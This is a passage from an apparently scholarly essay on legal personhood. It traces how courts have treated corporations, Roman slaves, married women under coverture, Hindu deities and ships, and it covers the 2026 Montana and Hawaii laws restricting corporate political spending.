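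Both methods need at least one guilty individual, and *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) shows what may happen without one. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that 31 times by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew in their jobs.

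Suppose a teller sees a customer use several cheques to withdraw $14,000 but thinks that each cheque counts separately, while a colleague in head office knows the rule but has never heard of the customer. Neither employee knows that the bank must file a report, but the judge's instruction would treat the bank as knowing it, because the instruction combined what the employees knew. The appeals court approved the instruction because large companies divide up their work and could otherwise avoid liability by keeping each employee ignorant of what the others were doing. The bank in the case paid a fine of $1.24 million.

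Employees' knowledge is easier to add up than their intent. The teller and her colleague each know part of the truth, but neither has decided to break the law, and combining what they know doesn't show that anyone has. The trial judge partly allowed for this by requiring the jury to find also that the bank had acted wilfully, either through an employee or through flagrant indifference to its duties. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money, because the company might then be liable even though no employee knew that anything was false.

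The older complaint that punishing a corporation hurts innocent people also persists. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction over the shredding of documents about the energy company Enron, and thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

### Whose rights are they?

Field and Alito held that a corporation's rights derive from the people behind it. This view explains *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) well. Alabama demanded the membership lists of a civil rights organisation, and the Court let the organisation refuse on behalf of its members, who had lost jobs and faced violence when their names became known. The view is much less convincing for a large listed company, whose shareholders include pension funds, foreign investors and people who disagree about politics. Dartmouth College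 has no shareholders. If rights passed from owner to company, the sole shareholder in *Braswell* should also have kept his right to withhold the records.

The rival view is that the rights belong to the corporation itself. This fits the separation between company and owner that Salomon relied on, but it is unclear why a company would need freedom of conscience. American judges have never chosen consistently between the two views. They have usually asked what purpose a particular right serves and whether it would still serve that purpose if a corporation held it.

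European law is clearer, at least about property. Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", so a company's right doesn't have to be derived from the rights of the people behind it. In *Agrotexim v. Greece* (1995), shareholders in a brewery complained that Athens had interfered with its land. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint because normally only the brewery itself could bring it. In 2014 the same court ordered Russia to pay almost €1.9 billion for its treatment of the oil company Yukos. Yukos no longer existed by then, so the court directed the money to its former shareholders, even though the rights violated were the company's.

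The contrast is clearest in cases about religion. In 1979 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the European Court of Human Rights, held that a profit-making company could not rely on freedom of religion to avoid a Swiss church tax. Under that ruling, Hobby Lobby, also a profit-making company, would probably have lost.

### Montana's attempt to withdraw a power

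A state creates corporations and chooses their powers, so perhaps it can stop them from spending money on elections by not granting them that power. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, developed this idea as a way around *Citizens United*. He told Reason (*Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026) that every corporate right is attached to a power that a state has granted. In his view, the justices wrongly assumed in 2010 that states would never change those powers. The argument revives the logic of ultra vires, except that the state sets the limit instead of the founders.

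A group called the Transparent Election Initiative took up the plan in Montana. An early draft revoked every power that Montana had granted to corporations, then gave back only those they needed for business (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). In *TEI v. Knudsen* (2026), the Montana Supreme Court unanimously kept the group's proposed constitutional amendment off the ballot because, according to the broadcaster KPAX, it made more than one substantive change at once. Two days later the group filed an ordinary statute instead, Initiative 194. Companies that break it would forfeit all their privileges to do business in Montana, according to Ballotpedia, an online guide to American elections.

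Voters passed the Montana Plan on 3 November 2026 by 65 per cent to 34. Opponents sued at 11.15 that night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The plaintiffs include several non-profit groups and the state Republican Party, which is not a corporation (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*) but benefits from corporate spending. News organisations are exempt from the ban.

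Hawaii had already passed a similar law, Act 11, which Governor Josh Green signed in May. It covers partnerships and nonprofits as well as companies, and applies to out-of-state businesses operating in Hawaii. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued in June. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced a second suit in September (*U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026).

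Owen Yeates, a lawyer for the Grassroot Institute, told Reason that individuals use corporations to exercise their own rights, so a state that silences a corporation also silences them. Moore answers that citizens can still spend their own money, and that no court has ever required a state to let corporations spend on politics. In Hohfeld's terms, the First Amendment gives speakers an immunity, because it prevents legislators from taking away their freedom to speak. Moore argues that this immunity has nothing to protect until a state gives a corporation the power to spend.

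This argument is ingenious, but most precedents are against it. Rehnquist argued much the same in *Bellotti* and lost. Kennedy wrote in *Citizens United* that a state may not make corporations give up First Amendment rights in return for the advantages of incorporation, and a court could easily see the new laws as doing the same thing in another form. Listeners' interests are another difficulty, since voters miss the same advertisement whether the state bans corporations from spending on it or never gives them the power to do so. But if the laws' challengers win, states may have to grant corporations a power that business does not require. In Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*, a legal expert named Greenwood expected even the present justices to have "some qualms" about turning corporate law into a constitutional matter.

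Neither state's government can be relied on to defend its law. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, believes the initiative infringes free speech and will not defend it (O'Neil, *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality*, 16 November 2026). The initiative's sponsors have asked to defend it themselves (O'Brien, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*, 2026). The case first went to Judge William Mercer, but by 19 November Judge Brian Morris had it. In 2011, as a member of Montana's Supreme Court, Morris voted to uphold the state's earlier ban on corporate political spending, which the US Supreme Court struck down the following year. Unless a court intervenes, the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

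Judge Leslie Kobayashi is hearing both Hawaii cases. As of 13 November, she had not ruled on either request to block Act 11, according to Wing (2026) in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, written for a group that supports the law. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027. Green is replacing the attorney general who has defended it, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators to ask Green's nominee, Matthew Dvonch, for his position on the law.

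## Slaves and married women

A slave in ancient Rome could run a shop, command a merchant ship and manage other slaves, but all the money he earned belonged to his owner. In eighteenth-century England, a woman who had traded alone for ten years generally lost the power to sue her customers by herself when she married, though nobody thought marriage had made her less capable. Ability did not determine these people's legal status. The purposes that status served explain more, but they were mostly the purposes of owners and husbands.

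### The Roman slave in business

Roman jurists knew that slaves were human beings. In his textbook, Gaius began the law of persons by dividing all men into free men and slaves (*Gai Institutiones*, trans. Poste, 1904). But he also explained that an owner acquired whatever his slave acquired, so a slave could bring in property for his master while having none of his own to offer a lender.

A Roman slave could not own property, but his master could let him manage a *peculium*, a fund kept separate from the master's own accounts. *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932), a translation of Roman jurists' writings, shows that this fund could grow to include land, debts that outsiders owed, and other slaves with funds of their own. The master still owned all of it and could take it back.

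Creditors sued the master. How much he owed depended on his part in the deal, as *Book IV* of the emperor Justinian's *Institutes* explains:

- If he had told the slave to make the contract, he owed the whole debt, because the other party had relied on his credit.
- If he had put the slave in charge of a ship or a shop, he owed the whole of any debt that the slave ran up in that job. The same rule applied if the captain was a free man.
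- If he knew that the slave was trading with the fund, he had to share the trading assets with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed.
- Otherwise, he owed whatever the slave had spent on the master's own needs, and beyond that only what was in the fund. He owed this much even if he had forbidden the contract.

When a creditor claimed against the fund, the master first deducted what the slave owed him. The jurist Ulpian justified this by presuming that the master had collected before anyone else.

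Suppose Stichus, a slave, has a fund worth 60 *aurei* (gold coins) and owes his master 25. Titius has lent him 50 for his cloth business, and Stichus cannot repay the loan.

| What the master did | What Titius can recover |
|---|---|
| He knew nothing of the loan or the business. | 35, which is the fund of 60 less the master's 25 |
| He knew nothing, but Stichus spent 20 of the loan repairing the master's house. | 50, made up of 20 for the repairs and 30 from the fund |
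| He knew that Stichus was using the whole fund for the business. | 40, while the master gets 20 |
| He told Stichus to borrow the money. | 50, even if the fund is empty |

In the third case, the debts come to 75 and the assets to 60, so each creditor gets 80 per cent. If only half the fund were in the cloth business, Titius would get just 20 from sharing that half, but he could get 35 by claiming against the whole fund instead. He could sue again for the rest if the fund later grew.

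The cap on the master's loss resembles a shareholder's limited liability. His deduction put him ahead of outside creditors, as Aron Salomon's debentures later did for Salomon. Chesterman (2026) notes in *From Slaves to Synths* that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have compared the peculium to possible arrangements for AI.

If a master emptied the fund to cheat creditors, he had to make good the loss. But Stichus, who might have spent years building up the fund, could not sue him for taking it.

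Some slaves did gain legal status from being useful. A slave under thirty could become a full citizen on being freed if his owner satisfied a council that there was a good reason, such as wanting him as a business agent. Other freed slaves received a lesser status, called Latin, and could earn citizenship later, in some cases through work that helped feed Rome. Under the emperor Claudius, a Latin could qualify by building a large ship and bringing grain to the city for six years. Under Trajan, a Latin could qualify by running a mill in Rome for three years and grinding at least a hundred measures of wheat a day.

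Most slaves had no such opportunities. The great majority worked on large estates, in quarries and mines or on galleys, but far more evidence survives about the better-off minority (Schermaier 2023, *The Position of Roman Slaves*).

### Surrendering the wrongdoer

If the slave Stichus stole a neighbour's silver, the neighbour sued Stichus's master, who could either pay damages or hand Stichus over. *Book IV* defends this choice on the ground that a slave's misdeed should not cost his master more than the slave himself. A similar rule applied to the owner of a horse that kicked someone. But Roman lawyers held that a slave could commit a wrong, while an animal could not because it lacked reason.

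If Stichus's master freed him before the neighbour sued, Stichus himself was liable for the theft. But if his master had injured him while he was a slave, Stichus could not sue over it, even after he was freed.

Fathers could once surrender their children in the same way, but this had died out by Justinian's time because it would have caused the father even more anguish than the child. The lawyers did consider feelings here, mainly the father's, but they kept the rule for slaves.

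### Persons when accused

The US Constitution gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of its slaves. James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 54*, defended this through an imagined southerner. The southerner argues that slaves are property because masters can sell them and force them to work. He says they are also persons, because the law protects them from violence and punishes them for violence they commit. He therefore approves of the Constitution viewing them in "the mixt character of persons and of property".

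Madison admitted that this reasoning was "a little strained" in places, but he accepted the result. His southerner conceded that if the laws restored the rights they had taken from slaves, nobody could refuse slaves equal representation. The argument did not depend on slaves lacking ability. The clause gave slaveholding states more seats without giving slaves the vote.

Forty-one years later, a North Carolina court showed how little protection from violence a slave might have. NC ANCHOR, an online history of the state, reprints the case, *State v. Mann* (1829). Lydia, a slave, belonged to Elizabeth Jones, an orphaned minor whose guardian hired Lydia out to John Mann for a year. When Mann began to punish Lydia for a small offence, she ran away. He shouted at her to stop, then shot and wounded her. A jury convicted him of assault, and he appealed.

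Judge Thomas Ruffin reversed the conviction. Lawyers had compared a master's authority to that of a parent or teacher, which courts could limit. Ruffin replied that a parent's authority serves the child's happiness and prepares the child to live among free people. He wrote of slavery, "The end is the profit of the master, his security and the public safety". He argued that nobody could persuade a slave that she was working for her own good, because even the most stupid person would know it was false. He concluded that she would obey only if the master's power over her body was absolute. Ruffin therefore treated slaves' understanding of their situation as a reason to leave them unprotected.

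Elizabeth was too young to manage her own affairs, so a guardian managed them for her. Ruffin also left in place the rule that someone who hired a slave might have to compensate the owner for a permanent loss of value. If Lydia's wound had lasting effects, Elizabeth might have recovered money for it, but Lydia could not.

Ruffin wrote that everyone must privately reject the principle he was applying. The novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe respected his candour, according to NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*, and abolitionist newspapers reprinted parts of the opinion to show what slavery required. There is some reason to doubt his regret, since the Advisory Commission on Portraits' *Report and Recommendation to the Supreme Court of North Carolina* (2020) refers to his active participation in the slave industry. The ruling was extreme. A judge in *State v. Reed* (1823) had denied that a master in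 North Carolina had absolute power over a slave's life, and historians know of few later cases that gave a hirer as much power as this one gave Mann.

In civil matters, judges could deny that slaves had a legal capacity even when nobody doubted their actual ability. In *Bailey v. Poindexter* (1858), Virginia's highest court considered a will that let slaves choose between freedom and public sale. The court held that they had no legal capacity to make the choice, although they could obviously have understood it.

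A year later, in *United States v. Amy*, a federal court in Virginia held that a slave was a person who could be sent to prison. Amy, whom Samuel Hairston owned, had stolen a letter from a post office. The statute punished "any person" who did so with two to ten years in prison. Hairston's lawyer, John Howard, argued that she was not a legal person, since she had no property to pay a fine with and no liberty to lose. He added that a jury of her peers would have to consist of twelve slaves. The prosecutor asked the judges to look at Amy to see that she was a person.

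Chief Justice Taney, who had written the *Dred Scott* opinion two years earlier, ruled against Howard. He noted that the Constitution called slaves persons even where it protected their owners. He also worried that if the statute did not cover slaves, a criminal could train one to rob post offices, and the slave could not testify against him. Taney concluded that Amy had a "twofold character". Her owner could ask the law to protect her as property, but as a person she had to obey the law. The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)* points out that this reasoning imposed obligations on slaves but gave rights only to slaveholders.

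Taney also used the distinction to decide when the government had to pay. If the army took a slave to drive wagons, it was using property and owed the owner compensation. If a court imprisoned a slave, it was punishing a person, and the Constitution did not require the government to compensate the owner.

Howard was defending Hairston's interests rather than Amy's. He told the court, "She ought to be whipped, and sent about her business". He feared that prison in Washington would bring her close to people who might help her escape to the North. Taney's ruling sent Amy to prison for at least two years, but it may have given her a better chance of freedom than a win for Howard would have.

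### What a wife lost

Suppose Hannah, a single woman of thirty, runs a bakery in London in 1765. She can own her oven, borrow money and sue a customer who does not pay. If she marries, her oven and her earnings ordinarily become her husband's. She can no longer sue over an injury or a debt unless he agrees and joins the case.

Lawyers called her new position coverture. *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture, 1765* explains that husband and wife became one person in law, and that marriage suspended the woman's "very being or legal existence". Blackstone overstated this, as his own exceptions show. Hannah could still be tried and punished for a crime, and church courts let her sue without her husband. She could also act as his attorney, because she would then be representing him. But judges treated most deeds she made on her own account as void or voidable.

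A married woman could also regain her legal powers without any change in herself. If a court banished her husband, she could sue alone, and if he died, she could make contracts again as a widow. Gaius had similarly doubted that women's abilities explained why many adult women in Rome needed guardians for important transactions. People defended this by saying that women were easily deceived, but he thought the reason more plausible than true, since women managed their own affairs.

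Blackstone also explained that a husband might be forcing his wife to act, so a judge questioned her privately before she transferred land by certain formal procedures. He claimed that most of her disabilities were for her "protection and benefit". A rule against pressured sales can protect a wife, but it is hard to see how giving her wages to her husband does so. He also recorded that under the old law a husband could moderately beat his wife because he had to answer for her misbehaviour. By Blackstone's time courts had come to doubt that power, though they still let a husband confine his wife for gross misconduct.

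Practice was less uniform than Blackstone described. Rich families could ask trustees to hold property for a married daughter, and courts of equity would enforce the trust. American treatise writers nevertheless copied his account, and it entered state law through their treatises, according to the National Constitution Center.

### The Married Women's Property Acts

In 1839, Mississippi passed one of the earliest American reforms letting married women own property in their own names, and most of the statute concerned slaves. A wife, who lacked full legal rights herself, could keep her slaves out of reach of her husband's creditors, but he still directed their work and took what it produced. The reform had little to do with women's abilities; the legislature was largely trying to protect family wealth after a financial crash.

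In England, the UK Parliament's *Act to amend the Law relating to the Property of Married Women* (1870) let a married woman keep what she earned in her own job or business and sue for it in her own name. Women who married after the Act could also keep some inheritances, including up to £200 under a will.

The UK Parliament's *Married Women's Property Act 1882* went much further. It let a wife own, sell and bequeath all kinds of property, make contracts and sue as if she were single, without needing a trustee. But her contracts bound only her separate property. If Hannah's granddaughter owed a flour merchant £80 and owned £50, he could take the £50 and wait for her to acquire more. His position was a little like that of Titius, who could return when the peculium grew, with the important difference that the granddaughter owned the fund.

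The *Married Women's Property Act 1882* removed many but not all of the disadvantages of coverture (Hayward, 2017). UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Married Women and Tortfeasors) Act 1935* made a wife liable for her own debts in the same way as a single woman and ended the rule that made her husband liable for wrongs she committed. Ireland adopted similar rules in 1957.

### What the reformers argued

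Abolitionists argued from ability, from shared humanity and from suffering, often in the same work. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, used all three arguments in *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?* (1852). He refused to prove that a slave was a man, because slaveholders had already admitted it. He said Virginia could put a black man to death for seventy-two crimes, but a white man for only two of them. Such laws made sense only if the slave was a "moral, intellectual and responsible being". He also pointed out that Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read but had no such laws about cattle.

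Douglass listed the work that black Americans did as builders, clerks, lawyers and teachers, and then described the whippings and the auctions. He cited their abilities to expose an excuse for slavery, not as something slaves had to prove before they could be free. Seven years later, Taney accepted much the same premise about slaves' responsibility and relied on it to send Amy to prison.

Other abolitionists put more weight on suffering. In *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), Theodore Weld collected testimony about floggings and hunger, and newspaper notices in which owners identified runaways by their scars. Angelina Grimké, who had grown up in a slaveholding family and helped him with the book, gave a more general reason in her *Letters to Catherine E. Beecher* (1838). "Human beings have rights, because they are moral beings," she wrote, and she applied this to women as well as slaves.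 Her argument relies on an ability, but one she thought all human beings shared by nature.

If rights depend on ability, anyone who seems less able can be denied them. Thomas Jefferson recognized this problem in an 1809 letter to the French abolitionist Henri Grégoire. Whatever black people's degree of talent, he wrote, "it is no measure of their rights", just as Isaac Newton's superior mind had not made him lord over other people. Jefferson still owned slaves until he died. Sojourner Truth, who had been a slave in New York, made a similar point at a women's rights convention in Ohio in 1851. According to a newspaper report from the time, she said that she could do as much work as any man, and asked why, if a woman had a pint of intellect and a man a quart, the woman should not have her pint full.

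Campaigners for married women also combined these arguments. In 1848, the convention at Seneca Falls, New York, declared that the law made a wife "civilly dead" and complained that she lost even her wages. One of its resolutions based equal rights on the human race's shared "capabilities and responsibilities". Beard (1946), in *Woman as a Force in History*, notes that American reformers repeatedly quoted Blackstone's passage on coverture. It was useful to them because it described the wife's position so starkly.

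Caroline Norton, an English writer whose estranged husband claimed her earnings, based her case for reform mainly on the injustice she had suffered. In *A Letter to the Queen* (1855), she accepted that women were naturally inferior to men but demanded that the law protect them. John Stuart Mill also supported reform but disagreed with Norton about whether women were men's equals. He argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that nobody could know women's natural abilities while society restricted their lives so heavily. He added that there was no need to forbid women to do what they could not do anyway.

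### Whom the protections served

A Roman slave whose owner treated him with intolerable cruelty could take refuge at a temple or a statue of the emperor. If officials confirmed the cruelty, the emperor Antoninus required the owner to sell him. The jurist Gaius approved, comparing the rule to the one that stopped spendthrifts from wasting their estates. The slave escaped a cruel owner but remained a slave. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had owned.

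Grants by function were sometimes very valuable to the people who received them, such as a freed miller who became a Roman citizen or an English wife who could keep her wages after 1870. But each grant covered a particular activity. The miller's grant gave his slaves nothing, and the wife's did not protect her from her husband's violence.

In 1891, nine years after Parliament had let married women own property freely, Edmund Jackson seized his wife outside a church in Lancashire and locked her in his house. The Court of Appeal ordered her release and rejected the claim that a husband could imprison his wife. English judges took another century to hold that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife. In *R v R* (1991), Lord Keith said that modern marriage was a partnership of equals, in which a wife was no longer her husband's "subservient chattel".

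## Hindu deities and ships

A Roman slave could run a shop but own nothing, whereas judges in British India let stone and metal images of Hindu deities own farmland. American judges held ships guilty of piracy. These rulings met practical needs. Land donated for worship needed an owner, and people with claims against a shipowner overseas needed something nearby to sue. The judges could meet these needs without believing that an idol could manage a farm or that a ship could plan a robbery.

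### A gift to a god

Suppose a widow gives a rice field to the image of Krishna in her village temple, so that the rent will pay for lamps and daily offerings of food. Under Indian law, the deity now owns the field. If the priest owned it, he could sell it. A manager called a shebait collects the rent, pays for the worship and goes to court on the deity's behalf. If he sells the field to pay for his son's wedding, a court can cancel the sale.

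Hindus endowed temples long before the British arrived, and kings sometimes intervened when managers abused their position. In its judgment on a disputed holy site at Ayodhya, the Supreme Court of India (2019) reviewed how colonial judges took over this task. At Dakor, in western India, offerings to a temple had grown far beyond the cost of its services, and the attendants claimed them as their own. In a decision reported in 1888, Justice West complained that the attendants treated the god as a deity when they invited gifts but as "a mere block of stone" when they wanted to keep them. He held that the deity could own cash and jewels as well as land, and that whoever took charge of this property had to use it for the temple's purposes.

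The lawyer Gautam Patel, whom the court quotes, thinks it likely that British officials also wanted to know who owned temple land so that they could tax it. In his account, the managers clearly did not own it, and temples grew and changed, so the idol was the most permanent candidate. Judges could have chosen a different owner. In 1904 Justice Ayyangar of the Madras High Court thought that the worshippers could hold the property as a corporate body, and that the choice between them and the idol made no practical difference.

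### The god who moved house

Mutty Lal Mullick, a rich man in Calcutta who died in 1846, installed a family deity in his house. His adopted son Jadulal later built a hall for its worship between two family houses. In 1888 Jadulal dedicated premises to the deity by a deed that barred anyone from removing the image unless the family provided another hall worth at least as much. After he died, his three sons took year-long turns conducting the worship. The second son, Pramatha, lived elsewhere and took the image home for his turns in 1911 and 1914. When he wanted to take it again in 1917, his brother Pradyumna, who had recently come of age, said that the deed forbade it.

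The dispute reached the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for British India. One side's lawyer had argued in Calcutta that Jadulal owned the images outright and, when pressed, said Jadulal could have thrown them into the river. Lord Shaw (1925), in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, rejected this. He held that an idol was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued, and that its shebait had powers like those of a manager of an infant heir's estate. Jadulal's deed had given the deity a building but had not made the deity property. Shaw concluded that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected". The shebait would express that will, as long as he kept the worship reverent and did not exclude the rest of the family.

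During Pramatha's year, the idol's will would in practice be Pramatha's. The judges saw that nobody had represented the idol separately, although the result might affect it deeply, and that the women of the family could join the worship but not manage it. The Privy Council therefore sent the case back to Calcutta. It wanted the court there to bring in the women as parties, draw up a scheme of worship and appoint a disinterested "next friend" to speak only for the idol. Shaw wrote as if the idol had wishes, but his solution was to find it an honest representative, much as a court might for a baby whose relatives were fighting over its house.

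### A deity's tax bill

In *Yogendra Nath Naskar v Commissioner of Income Tax* (1969), India's Supreme Court had to decide whether a deity was an "individual" under the income tax law. Justice Ramaswami saw no reason why a deity that could own property, collect rent and sue should not also pay tax through its shebaits.

The legal person being taxed was the deity as a symbol of what the donor wanted done, not God. "Neither God nor any supernatural being could be a person in law," Ramaswami wrote. He also rejected the theory that an image becomes a legal person when priests consecrate it, a ceremony in which, for believers, the god enters the image. Devotees might believe that the idol was the god in person, but he thought this was not the law's concern.

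English judges dealt with the same distinction in *Bumper Development Corporation v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1991). In 1976 a labourer in Pathur, a village in Tamil Nadu, found a buried bronze of the god Siva and sold it to a dealer. Bumper, a Canadian company, bought it in good faith in London in 1982 from another dealer, who had given it a false history. The police seized it. India, the state of Tamil Nadu, the ruined temple at Pathur and a sacred stone from the temple all claimed it.

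English law did not treat a temple as a legal person, but the Court of Appeal let the temple sue through a human representative out of respect for Indian law, and held that its claim to the bronze was better than Bumper's. Nobody had doubted that Bumper could take part, though as a corporation it had no more of a mind than the temple. According to the passage that the Supreme Court of India quotes, God could not be the owner, because if every endowment belonged to the one Supreme Being, the same person would be on both sides whenever two temples sued each other.

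### The birthplace at Ayodhya

Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born on a site in Ayodhya, in northern India. A mosque stood there for centuries until a crowd demolished it in 1992. Litigation over the site began in 1885. In 1989 a suit named two supposed legal persons as plaintiffs, the deity Ram and the birthplace. Their lawyers argued that if the land was a person, nobody could own, possess or divide it.

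The five judges of the Supreme Court of India accepted the deity as a legal person, a status no party disputed, but unanimously refused to recognise the land as one. They reasoned that a legal system can in theory make anything a legal person, even an abstract idea, but should give it only the rights needed for the purpose it was created to serve. Courts had recognised Hindu deities so that somebody could receive a donor's gift, and so that judges could protect the gift from outsiders and dishonest managers. The judges concluded that, strictly speaking, the legal person is the "pious purpose" of the endowment, and the deity's image is its visible form.

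Two older cases from Bengal supported this. In one, a man who died in 1890 left property for the worship of the goddess Kali, but nobody consecrated the image until 1894. A rule of Hindu law allowed gifts only to sentient beings, and when he died there was not even an idol to receive this one. The Calcutta High Court upheld the gift. "The pious purpose is still the legatee," Chief Justice Jenkins wrote, so the gift did not depend on the image. This is a rare case in which a legal rule depended on something like inner experience, and the judges held that the rule did not apply to dedications.

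In the other case, a river washed away an image of Siva that the Maharaja of Burdwan had endowed. He replaced it, but the family who held the endowed land refused to worship the new image, saying that their duties had ended with the old one. The judges disagreed, since the family had received the land for a purpose that continued after the first image was lost. Hindus also routinely immerse images in water in worship, and the Supreme Court saw no reason why that should end an endowment.

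The judges held that the land at Ayodhya was different because nobody had dedicated it to anything, so there was no donor's wish to carry out. It also had no agreed boundaries. The lawyers proposed the path that pilgrims walk around the site in prayer, but the judges answered that pilgrims walk it to worship, not to mark out property. The lawyers then argued that the land was a *swayambhu*, a deity that reveals itself in nature, like a rock in the shape of a god. The judges accepted that a natural object might qualify, but only devotees' beliefs distinguished this plot from any other. If belief were enough, people could make the same claim for the place where a god had married.

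The judges worried mainly about how making the land a person would affect others with claims to it. Someone who occupies land openly for long enough can gain title to it, and an owner who waits too long to sue can lose it. Neither rule could apply if the land were a person, because nobody can possess a person, so one community's belief would defeat every rival claim. The judges called this a "trojan horse" and thought it incompatible with India's secular constitution. Personhood was also unnecessary, since ordinary property law could decide who owned the site and protect the worshippers.

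This last group of reasons is stronger than the point about dedication. The judges recognised the deity Ram "even absent any express dedication or trust", because centuries of worship were enough to show a purpose, but people had revered the birthplace for centuries too. Recognising the deity let it try to prove that it owned the land, whereas recognising the land itself as a person would have settled the ownership dispute.

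The judges refused to grant the land personhood, but the Hindu side still won. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Ayodhya Title Dispute*, they awarded the title to the deity based on evidence of who had used and possessed the site. They also ordered the government to give the Muslim side five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya.

Some lower courts still look for an idol. In 2026 the Allahabad High Court dismissed a suit by devotees who said that a donor had endowed a deity, the legal news site LiveLaw reported. The judges found that the deed was a private gift. They also reasoned that no juristic person had come into existence because nobody had ever installed an idol. The finding about the deed would have been enough to dismiss the suit, and the remark about the idol is hard to reconcile with the Kali case.

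### Mosques, minors and a celibate god

In the Shahid Ganj case (1940), the Privy Council had faced a claim like the one for the birthplace. A Muslim donor had dedicated a mosque in Lahore in 1722, but Sikhs had occupied it since 1762. It was demolished in 1935 with at least the connivance of its Sikh custodians. Eighteen plaintiffs, including the mosque itself, sued to have it rebuilt. Sir George Rankin expressed "some surprise" that anyone should compare a building for prayer with a Hindu deity. He noted that if the mosque was a person, it owned property rather than being property, and the time limits for recovering land might not apply to it. The plaintiffs lost, and the Sikhs kept the site.

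Some judges in the Punjab had called mosques juristic persons. Rankin thought their decisions supported, at most, personhood for the mosque as an institution, not for the building. Hindu idols and mosques were treated differently because the two religions had different rules about gifts and worship. In 2000, India's Supreme Court held that the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, is a juristic person. Sikhs do not worship idols, but they regard the book as their living Guru, so it could hold a Sikh temple's property as an idol holds a Hindu temple's.

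Lawyers often extend Shaw's comparison between a deity and an infant heir by calling the deity a perpetual minor, because unlike a child it will never take over from its guardian. The comparison can help worshippers. In 1967 the Supreme Court let a worshipper sue for temple land that the manager had improperly sold, reasoning that someone must be able to act for an idol when its guardian acts against its interests. But the comparison also creates a problem with time limits, because Indian law gives children extra time to sue, until some years after they come of age. A deity that never comes of age could reclaim land centuries after losing it. The Supreme Court rejected that conclusion in the Ayodhya case, so a deity resembles a child only in needing someone to act for it. The court still held, on other grounds, that the deity had sued in time.

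Judges have also declined to give a deity constitutional rights. The temple at Sabarimala, in Kerala, is dedicated to Ayyappa, whom devotees regard as eternally celibate. By custom, it excluded women aged 10 to 50. In September 2018 the Supreme Court held by four votes to one that the exclusion was unconstitutional, as Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference Day 16* recounts. Defenders of the custom had argued that Ayyappa had a constitutional right to preserve his celibacy. Justice Chandrachud replied that a deity may have limited legal rights, such as the right to own property, without having constitutional ones. He took the individual human being to be the basic unit of the Constitution.

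Justice Malhotra, the only dissenter, would have upheld the custom mainly on the basis of the rights of Ayyappa's devotees. Her approach avoids a difficulty with the deity's claimed right to remain celibate. A next friend can protect a deity's land without knowing what the deity feels, but that right is supposed to protect the god's own way of life, so a court would have to decide whose account of it to believe.

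In 2019 the Supreme Court referred wider questions about religious freedom to a larger bench. Nine judges finished hearing them on 14 May 2026, according to The Wire's *SC Reserves Verdict in Sabarimala Reference After 16 Days of Hearing*. They considered how far other constitutional rights limit those of worshippers and religious groups, so they may not need to address Ayyappa's own rights. On 25 November, Justice Nagarathna said the verdict was likely by 18 December (Mohanty, 2026, *Sabarimala case*).

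### Why sue a ship?

Suppose a yard in Houston is owed $200,000 for repairing the engine of a freighter that is due to leave on Friday. The freighter's owner is a foreign company with no other property in Texas. By the time the yard has sued abroad, the company may have sold the ship and closed down. The yard can instead bring a claim in federal court against the freighter itself. A marshal arrests the ship, and the owner's insurer will usually promise to pay any judgment so that the ship can sail. If nobody comes forward, the court can sell the ship and use the money to pay the yard and other claimants.

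Lawyers call this an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing. In 1881 the English judge Sir George Jessel explained that a claimant could win such a case "without a single person being named from beginning to end". The yard also has a maritime lien, a claim on the ship that normally continues after a private sale.

Two main theories explain these rules. The personification theory treats the ship as a legal person that can make contracts and commit wrongs. The procedural theory treats arresting the ship as only a way to make its owner come to court and provide security. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) takes the second view. It points out that the United States once sued 422 casks of wine, and that this gave the court authority over the casks without making them responsible for anything. The two theories lead to the same result for the yard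 in Houston, but to different results when the owner has done nothing wrong.

### Guilty ships and innocent owners

In 1822 an American warship captured the *Palmyra*, an armed Spanish vessel that the US government accused of piracy, and brought it to Charleston. The owners argued that the government could not confiscate the ship until a court had convicted someone. In *The Palmyra* (1827), Justice Story of the US Supreme Court wrote that no conviction was necessary because "the thing is here primarily considered as the offender". The owners still got their ship back, because the justices were evenly divided on whether the evidence justified taking it.

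The owners of the *Malek Adhel* were less lucky. The ship left New York in 1840 on a trading voyage to Mexico, and on the way its captain began stopping and firing on other ships. In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), Story accepted that the owners knew nothing about this but still allowed the government to confiscate the ship, though not their cargo. He again called the ship the offender, and he justified seizing ships on practical grounds, as the only adequate way to suppress such crimes or compensate the victims. Treating the ship as guilty was a way to make owners choose their captains carefully.

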